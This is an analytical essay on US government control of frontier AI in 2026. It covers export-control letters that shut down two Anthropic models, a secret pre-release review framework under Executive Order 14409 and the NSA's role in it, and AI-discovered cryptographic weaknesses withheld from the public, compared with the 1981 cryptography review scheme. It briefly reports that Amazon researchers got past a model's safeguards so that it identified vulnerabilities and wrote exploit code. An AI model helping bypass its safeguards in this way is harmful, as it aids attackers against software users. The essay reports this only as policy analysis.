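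The law also covers transfers within the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that US citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign persons.

If an Indian engineer on a work visa joins a lab in San Francisco and reads its training code, the law treats the lab as having exported the code to India, even though the code never left California. Whether the lab needed a licence depends on whether that kind of code is on the control list and requires a licence for India. Cremean found in 2025 that the list's software controls covered only niche AI systems, so a lab could ordinarily employ this engineer without a licence.

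BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, can send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public comment period. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish them, although they often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A lab that received a letter about its training code would have to deny access to any engineer covered by the requirement until it had a licence.

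Suppose the same engineer had instead become a doctoral student on an open university project and read nearly identical code there. If the project meets the publication test, its code falls outside the export rules and the student can read it freely. A letter shouldn't change this, because the regulation Commerce used in 2026 covers only items already subject to the rules.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

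In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new entry as a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, but excluded open-weight models. A company could therefore work out before training whether it would need a licence to send the weights abroad. The entry was numbered 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

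The rule gave most companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the administration had not formally rescinded the rule, although many accounts, including the Harvard essay, say it had. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. The auditors also concluded that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress.

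BIS had meanwhile sent the White House a final rule, apparently meant to rescind parts of the old one, but withdrew it in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May 2026 the regulations therefore still contained a control on the weights of frontier models, with a numerical threshold and an exclusion for open weights. Officials had orders to ignore the control.

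The old rule would have been of limited use in the dispute that followed, because it controlled the transfer of weights, and by June officials were worried about what a customer could do with a model whose weights never left the company's servers.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity could use it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic let the government preview the model before release.

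At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg later obtained the letter, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's account.

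Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the licence requirement applied only to foreigners.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

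The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the controls. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

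Anthropic later tested this and reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the capability in the Amazon report would fail the Corson panel's sole-source test. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in the report, so they can't show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained from Fable by the same method.

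The letter led Anthropic to make concessions to the government that look much like the terms of a research contract. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic then publicly promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing the safeguards) and computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with agencies.

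When the Pentagon cancelled its business with Anthropic, the company kept the restrictions the Pentagon objected to. The cancellation cost Anthropic only one customer's revenue, whereas the June letter cut off every customer at once. HSF Kramer concludes that a company in this position may do better by negotiating than by suing.

Such powerful controls also do a lot of damage. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees could keep a lab's own researchers from fixing the fault that had alarmed the government, and over time make such researchers harder to recruit. The Corson panel's proposal for gray-area research would have barred only nationals of designated countries, under a written agreement. Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians, and was imposed without any agreement.

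Officials also never explained why they chose Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that they had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. This is circumstantial evidence of a grudge, but the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act. A published threshold would have made that suspicion much easier to test, because anyone could have asked which other models crossed it.

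### Whether access or an answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, the regulation on "is informed" letters about military intelligence, applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some basis for fearing this, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

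Members of Congress also asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

The harder legal question is whether the users received any technology. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill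 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's best reply is that foreign users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, from which an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code with difficulty. The rules still say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules but less reassuring about the danger, given the White House's complaints about distillation by Chinese labs. Even so, distillation requires a great many answers from the model, so a limit on the number of answers would fit the danger better than a ban on every foreign user.

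Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves exports. The export rules cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. Information needed to develop or use such a tool counts as technology, so a model that writes a working attack may have produced controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. On this theory, an answer to a foreign student in Boston could be a deemed export. An answer that only repeated a public textbook would not be, because the rules exclude published information.

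This theory would support a much narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Commerce could require a licence for a defined class of answers, and the company could block them with its filters. But Lutnick's letter named two models and did not identify any controlled item they would help someone build. It also restricted answers that did not yet exist, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The theory would also be hard to apply, because a lab would have to decide the export status of millions of answers as its model wrote them.

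Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and that a model and its answers are informational material of a kind Congress has protected in sanctions law. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the restriction Legion had challenged. Anthropic had the most at stake, but it negotiated rather than going to court.

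### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses first.

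The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the model may stay with trusted partners.

The order also does not define a covered model in a way that developers could apply themselves. Agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The test is limited to cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a lab learns about the standard it has to meet.

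Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence to develop, publish or release a model. That clause responded to a dispute over an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days to review models. Lawfare, a legal news site, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony with hours to go, after phone calls from Sacks and technology leaders. Their loudest objection was that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. They also objected that a voluntary system could turn into licensing.

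The administration argues for a voluntary scheme in the order's opening section. Trump credits the industry's growth to removing his predecessor's constraints, and promises to work closely with companies to get the best and most secure technology to users quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence while keeping the country's lead.

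A voluntary scheme doesn't need a new statute, and it avoids most of the First Amendment problems that a compulsory licence would raise. Agencies could set it up in two months, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for attackers to learn which abilities the NSA fears most and for developers to train their models to pass. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that secret benchmarks and federal determinations could still become a form of gatekeeping that favours established companies.

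### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

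Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, had filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the text, the names of the companies taking part, and the government's legal authority. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the suit the organisation filed on 1 September against the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies. The organisation supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but complains that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products, and to which customers, without any outside check.

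On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the documents in September. The government did have to supply a list describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The list reveals a good deal about how the system works:

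- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, although Constantin had reported in August that the framework itself was not classified.
- The record that the government cites on legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May. It withheld that draft as privileged.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September. They identify the partners that officials had cleared to receive a covered model before its release.

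Officials were already approving named customers when the earliest of those messages was sent, five weeks before they finished the framework for those approvals.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. It points out that without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, links this to the June letter, arguing that the use of export controls against Anthropic made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every lab now knows what the government can do to a model it dislikes. The argument also has support outside the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for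 American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's description of the arrangement as a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI received no public order, but a competitor had just lost its two best models for two weeks. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of pre-release review.

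Some evidence points the other way. Labs have their own reasons to want their models tested, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models days before the June letter arrived. No lab has publicly reported suffering for refusing a review. Calling the system "licensing" is also slightly generous. A licence usually protects a holder who keeps to its terms, but a lab that takes part in the review gets no assurance that officials will leave the model alone afterwards. Anthropic let the government preview its model and received an export order three days after release.

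### The NSA's part in reviewing models

Before 2026, CAISI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, ran most of the government's tests of frontier models. The June order moved the central decision to the NSA. By late August, the agency's deputy director had said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

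The fullest account of what the NSA does with this access is VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026). VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Task Force". Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the agency.

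VandeHei doesn't name the models, give dates or explain what a rejection involved. An official may have forbidden a release, or a lab may have changed its plans after hearing bad test results. If officials did forbid releases, they could not have done so under Executive Order 14409, which disclaims that power. They would have needed the company's consent or another power to threaten it with, such as an export letter, and the order leaves such powers untouched.

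VandeHei approves of the government's work with the labs because, he argues, no federal agency other than the NSA has the expertise and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle a sudden failure of encryption. That is a good argument for having the NSA run the tests, but a weaker one for having it also decide, in secret, which models need restricting. The NSA is also a spy agency and may want early access to a model for its own use, so a lab could reasonably wonder whether the agency delayed a release to review the model or to use it.

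### Comparison with NSDD-189

NSDD-189 gave university scientists a short public text, a definition of the work it covered and a default in favour of openness. Export controls and pre-release review give privately funded frontier AI labs less of all three.

| | NSDD-189 | The June 2026 export letter | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes | Regulations public, letter confidential until Bloomberg published it | Order public, framework and benchmark secret |
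| Defined scope | Federally funded research whose results are ordinarily published | Two named models and every foreign person | Models above a secret threshold for cyber ability |
| Route of appeal | None in the directive; a university can refuse the award | Negotiation or a lawsuit | None in the order; a lab can decline to take part |
| Protection for open work | Unrestricted unless classified | Published work is outside the export rules | No explicit exemption in the order |

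Export controls can take the form of published rules. The neglected 2025 rule on weights was public, had a numerical threshold and did not restrict open models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new control, in a category it keeps for items it has not yet classified, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know when to expect an objection. Officials chose a private letter because it was fast, much as their predecessors had sent a telegram to San Diego on the eve of the 1982 optics conference.

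Secrecy about what the rules cover harms a lab more than it would have harmed a university. A university scientist could usually learn before starting work whether an agency would classify it, but a lab has to ask the government about a model in development, and it will have spent much of the money before it has a model to test.

The old settlement gave scientists less room to appeal than its defenders sometimes suggest. The directive gave them no right to challenge an agency, and the rules on classification still allow only limited challenges inside the government. Scientists were protected mainly because they could turn down the money and work on something else. Executive Order 14409 likewise creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and on paper a lab can decline the review. But the government may then withdraw the lab's product from the market by letter, whereas a university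 that refused a classified contract in 1985 did not have to fear losing the rest of its work.

Export law comes closest to NSDD-189 in its treatment of open work. The rules don't cover published papers and probably don't cover open weights. An open-weight model just before release is a less clear case. Its weights are still private then, so a letter might apply to them, but an order to stop the developer from posting them would raise the question of prior restraint. Allen describes the August framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. If that is accurate, a lab can avoid the review by releasing its model openly, even though that is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

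Export controls and pre-release review deal mainly with models, and neither was designed for a discovery that a lab makes with one. A proof that weakens an encryption system may fit on a few pages, and a mathematician can use it without access to the model used to find it. Once the lab posts the proof, the export rules no longer apply. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing the model but has no procedure for reviewing the paper. Officials who want such a result withheld have to persuade the people who found it not to publish.

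## Withheld encryption findings in 1981 and 2026

In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods, and the NSA had no clear legal power to stop them. In 1981 it secured a voluntary scheme in which authors could show it their manuscripts before publication. In 2026 it had to ask AI companies for similar voluntary cooperation.

### Why number theory worried a spy agency

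Governments had long dominated the study of codes. In 1976 three researchers in California, Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, proposed a system in which anyone could encode a message to a person but only that person could decode it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, found a practical method the next year. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, explains how it works. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and keeps them secret, but publishes their product n and another number a. A sender turns the message into a number M and computes

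C = M^a mod n

which is the remainder after dividing M^a by n. The recipient recovers M by computing C^x mod n, having chosen x so that ax leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p is 3 and q is 11, then n is 33, and a could be 3 and x could be 7. The message 4 becomes 31, and raising 31 to the seventh power gives a remainder of 4 again.

An eavesdropper who split n back into p and q could work out x and read everything. That is easy when n is 33, but nobody knew a practical way to do it for a random number of a hundred digits. A better way of factoring whole numbers would break the code, so a result in pure mathematics could matter to the NSA.

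Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the government feared foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, discover that their existing codes were weak, or learn something about American ones. Codes also stay in service for a long time; in 1982 the NSA was designing equipment for use through 2030.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warning that talks at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. His letter gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure their universities' legal support.

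The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret. It threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and gave him no reason for the order or way to appeal it. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

The NSA had more success with research grants. The NSF rejected a claim that only the NSA could fund cryptography, but agreed to let the agency comment on proposals. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that the NSA might fund the work instead. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated different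 terms for Rivest.

Officials had no such leverage over researchers without federal funding. In 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography.

### How the 1981 review worked

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

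The NSA wanted a law that would impose either compulsory review before publication or criminal penalties afterwards for material "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). The group refused to endorse this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they couldn't assess how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more willing to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, and in January 1981 they approved a two-year trial of one.

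Under the scheme, the NSA would consult the professional societies and then announce which topics it wanted to see papers on. An author who agreed to take part would send a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. If the author disagreed, a committee of five could review the dispute. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser three. Landau writes that they would hold top security clearances, so the agency could show them reasons it couldn't show the author. The committee could only advise the NSA, and the author was free to refuse the agency's requests.

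Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be a first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought withholding results would harm research quality, and that the NSA should protect the country by staying ahead of others. The Corson panel made much the same case the following year when it argued for security by accomplishment.

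Other scientists objected. An NSF advisory panel called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to hurt American research. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests but didn't endorse them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, encouraged authors to submit papers but didn't check whether they had.

Accounts differ on how many did so. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and the authors and the agency resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives the number as 35, with minor changes suggested to two. Pierce says the scheme failed, and quotes a book on the NSA that described it as "all but officially ignored".

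The counts don't fit that verdict well. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in under two years was at least a quarter of them. But MIT already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results, so some of those papers would have reached the agency without the scheme. The figures also leave out authors who had sensitive results and chose not to submit them, and those were the people the scheme most needed to reach. Nobody reported a case in which an author insisted on publishing a paper the NSA badly wanted stopped.

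The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might get past the review. Authors submitted papers to the journal and the agency at the same time, so referees could read such a paper before the agency had assessed it.

The trial of voluntary review ended without a settlement. Landau thought two years was too short to judge its effect on research. Pierce reported that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws when authors would not cooperate. Congress never made the review compulsory. Officials later relied on export licences for encryption software, which led to the Bernstein case in the 1990s.

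### Why the Corson panel doubted it would spread

The National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that the scheme was unlikely to suit other sensitive fields, though it was willing to consider it wherever the right conditions existed. Wallerstein, the panel's staff consultant, identified three unusual features of cryptography. Only a few dozen people worked on it, and most of them knew one another. The NSA used cryptography every day and had the expertise to judge a paper, and few papers caused difficulty.

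In most other sciences, an agency would have to deal with thousands of authors and would know much less about which results mattered. The panel therefore proposed writing the 60-day review for gray-area research into government contracts, where officials already had a relationship with the researcher.

In 2026 the NSA still had the expertise, and it had even fewer parties to persuade, because a handful of companies owned the most capable models. Sensitive findings were less certain to stay rare, because a model that can attempt thousands of mathematical problems in one project may produce them faster than a few dozen professors did.

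### What happened in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said exactly when their researchers made the discoveries. VandeHei reported in Axios on 6 December that the administration and the labs had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

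According to the same Axios report, the administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. A Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused the work at the NSA's request. One of the sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had largely stopped in November.

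On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a different subject, lattice cryptography. Lattices are the mathematics behind leading forms of post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The papers describe a theoretical attack that would need an enormously powerful quantum computer. Anthropic had shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anybody can now check the papers for mistakes, and outside experts have judged that the results don't threaten encryption in use.

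The public first learned of the withheld findings on 2 December, when the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies used the administration's term for advanced AI, "Super Intelligence" or SI. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies supported the advice.

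On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement. Soghoian (2026) summarises it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, apparently the lattice papers, and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt those standards faster and promised earlier dates for retiring the older ones. The statement named no algorithm and didn't appear to address the private disclosures.

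OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their part on 5 December. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

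Director of National Intelligence Clayton issued a statement the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated announcements as an attempt to calm people after a week of confusing warnings, during which the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

### The case for silence and the case against

The labs withheld the details to gain time. A software company can often fix an ordinary bug with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that relies on it, and many organisations have to replace equipment as well as programs. Matishak and Martin report that, before the discoveries became public, Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to complete the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier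 than they had intended. If they had published a working method in December 2026, attackers could have used it long before most organisations had finished converting.

Defenders can also act without seeing the method, since they need only install encryption that doesn't share the weakness. Withholding the method can't protect every message, however. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and new encryption doesn't protect messages they have already copied.

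Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objects to how the secrecy has worked. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to silence and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers by speaking out. The public is left with what he calls breadcrumbs, the hints and guesses that executives, engineers and former officials have posted. Some are alarming and others reassuring, and readers can't tell which rest on inside knowledge.

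He fears that this will cause panic and that organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which would cost more and cause more failures than a planned change. This is a serious weakness in the case for silence. An organisation with limited staff needs to know which systems to convert first, and NIST's statement gave little help with that. Officials could probably say more about which standards are affected without revealing how to attack them, although even that would show a rival where to look.

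Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet so that it could exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. But the question points to a conflict of interest, because the agency advising the labs on disclosure is responsible both for protecting American communications and for reading foreign ones, and a secret weakness can help it read foreign communications.

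Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back discoveries that threaten working systems while experts assess them and prepare a defence (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She opposes slowing the research itself, because mathematical discoveries won't stay inside national borders or a handful of labs, and adversaries could make them too. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she discloses in the article.

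The events of 2026 partly support her. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses within months, so the discoveries didn't depend on one team's rare insight. But both had some of the best models in the world, and a foreign lab with an older model might need longer. Neither company has said whether the weaknesses were the same.

The 1981 scheme applied to finished manuscripts, so an author could start the next project while the NSA read the last one, whereas a pause stops the next project. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Epoch AI and CAISI estimate a longer gap of roughly four to eight months for general abilities. Two months is between a quarter and a half of that lead.

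A pause could also leave defenders less prepared. The lattice papers concerned mathematics that the world will soon depend on, and Anthropic said the papers lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. If American labs stop looking for such problems, organisations may spend years moving to new encryption before anyone finds a flaw in it. The labs made a similar argument on 5 December, even though they had reportedly paused such work. They called early testing best practice and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

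### Professors and companies compared

| | The 1981 scheme | The 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the research | Universities, federal agencies and some companies | The labs, with private capital |
| Who could publish | The author, unless an agency classified work it had funded | The company, which consulted the government and held back |
| Who reviewed the work | The NSA, with a committee of five for disputes | The NSA and other agencies, under no published procedure |
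| What outsiders could check | The published papers and the rules of the scheme | Neither the weaknesses nor the methods |

In 1981 the NSA had to persuade individual professors, who built their careers on publishing and could ignore its advice. In 2026 it needed the agreement of a few companies that already controlled what their employees published. Reuters' sources said the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, but an employee who disagrees with it can't send the result to a journal without the company's permission.

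The companies also had less to lose by staying silent. They can advertise their models with other mathematical results. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, so a lab that published an attack would endanger its own data and customers, and would probably take much of the blame for any theft that followed. Their cooperation is weak evidence of how a lab would respond to a request to withhold something profitable, such as a cheaper way to train models.

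Outsiders now have to accept the word of the labs and the government that the weaknesses are real, limited and not urgent, whereas in 1981 they could count the papers under review and read those that were published. The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. But the NSA had briefed the centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Because the labs won't give discovery dates, outsiders also can't check how promptly the labs told the government or how long officials waited before warning the public.

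### From a request to a rule

The labs' withheld findings are close to the "blockbuster" that the NSA feared in 1982, and the voluntary approach worked better in their case than the agency had expected. Two companies took their results to the government before publishing them, although no contract, classification order or public law is known to have required it.

It is harder to judge how freely they agreed. During the talks that led to the 1981 scheme, the NSA signaled that it might seek a law instead. The labs had seen the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two newest models by letter in June 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle code-breaking research and who sees it. He may well believe this, but OpenAI's position also gives him good reason to say it.

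Earlier voluntary schemes suggest where this one could fail. Pierce recounts that the US government asked reporters to censor themselves during the First World War, with little effect, because publications outside the scheme printed the same information. A narrower code during the Second World War, which listed specific kinds of military information, worked well. The 2026 request was similarly narrow, and the few American companies able to do the work were easy to reach. But it doesn't bind foreign labs. Soghoian told Reuters that they will do the research Americans can't, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

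It is too early to know whether he is right. By early December 2026 nobody had publicly reported an attack that used the withheld weaknesses, but few organisations had had time to replace their encryption. No lab had openly refused to pause or tried to publish against the government's wishes, so the arrangement, like the one in 1981, was still untested in the hardest case.

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown the companies draft rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency is also considering requiring that it see significant code-breaking findings first, and limiting what commercial users can do with the models. Geo News reported that Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

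A compulsory first look would turn the 1981 review into what Davida had warned about. Clearances would go further, because the government ordinarily grants them only to US citizens and the labs employ cryptographers from many countries. One source said the government could classify some of these cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

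## Proposals for a new arrangement

The NSA's draft rules would cover only code-breaking research. Researchers, advocacy groups and members of Congress have suggested broader arrangements, though few meant to replace the Cold War bargain. Even so, under each proposal labs would accept some duty and get something in return. Each would also supply something that privately funded labs lack, such as a federal contract, a habit of publishing, or an early decision about what is secret.

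### Keep NSDD-189 for universities

The most cautious proposal would keep the terms that universities accepted in 1985 under NSDD-189. In *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) ask Congress to pass a resolution reaffirming the directive, and the president to sign it. They also oppose any new "sensitive but not classified" label for research.

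Frontier labs would remain what the directive calls industry. They would take on no obligations beyond those already in their contracts and the export rules, and would decide for themselves what to publish. Contracting agencies and the Commerce Department would continue to enforce the existing obligations.

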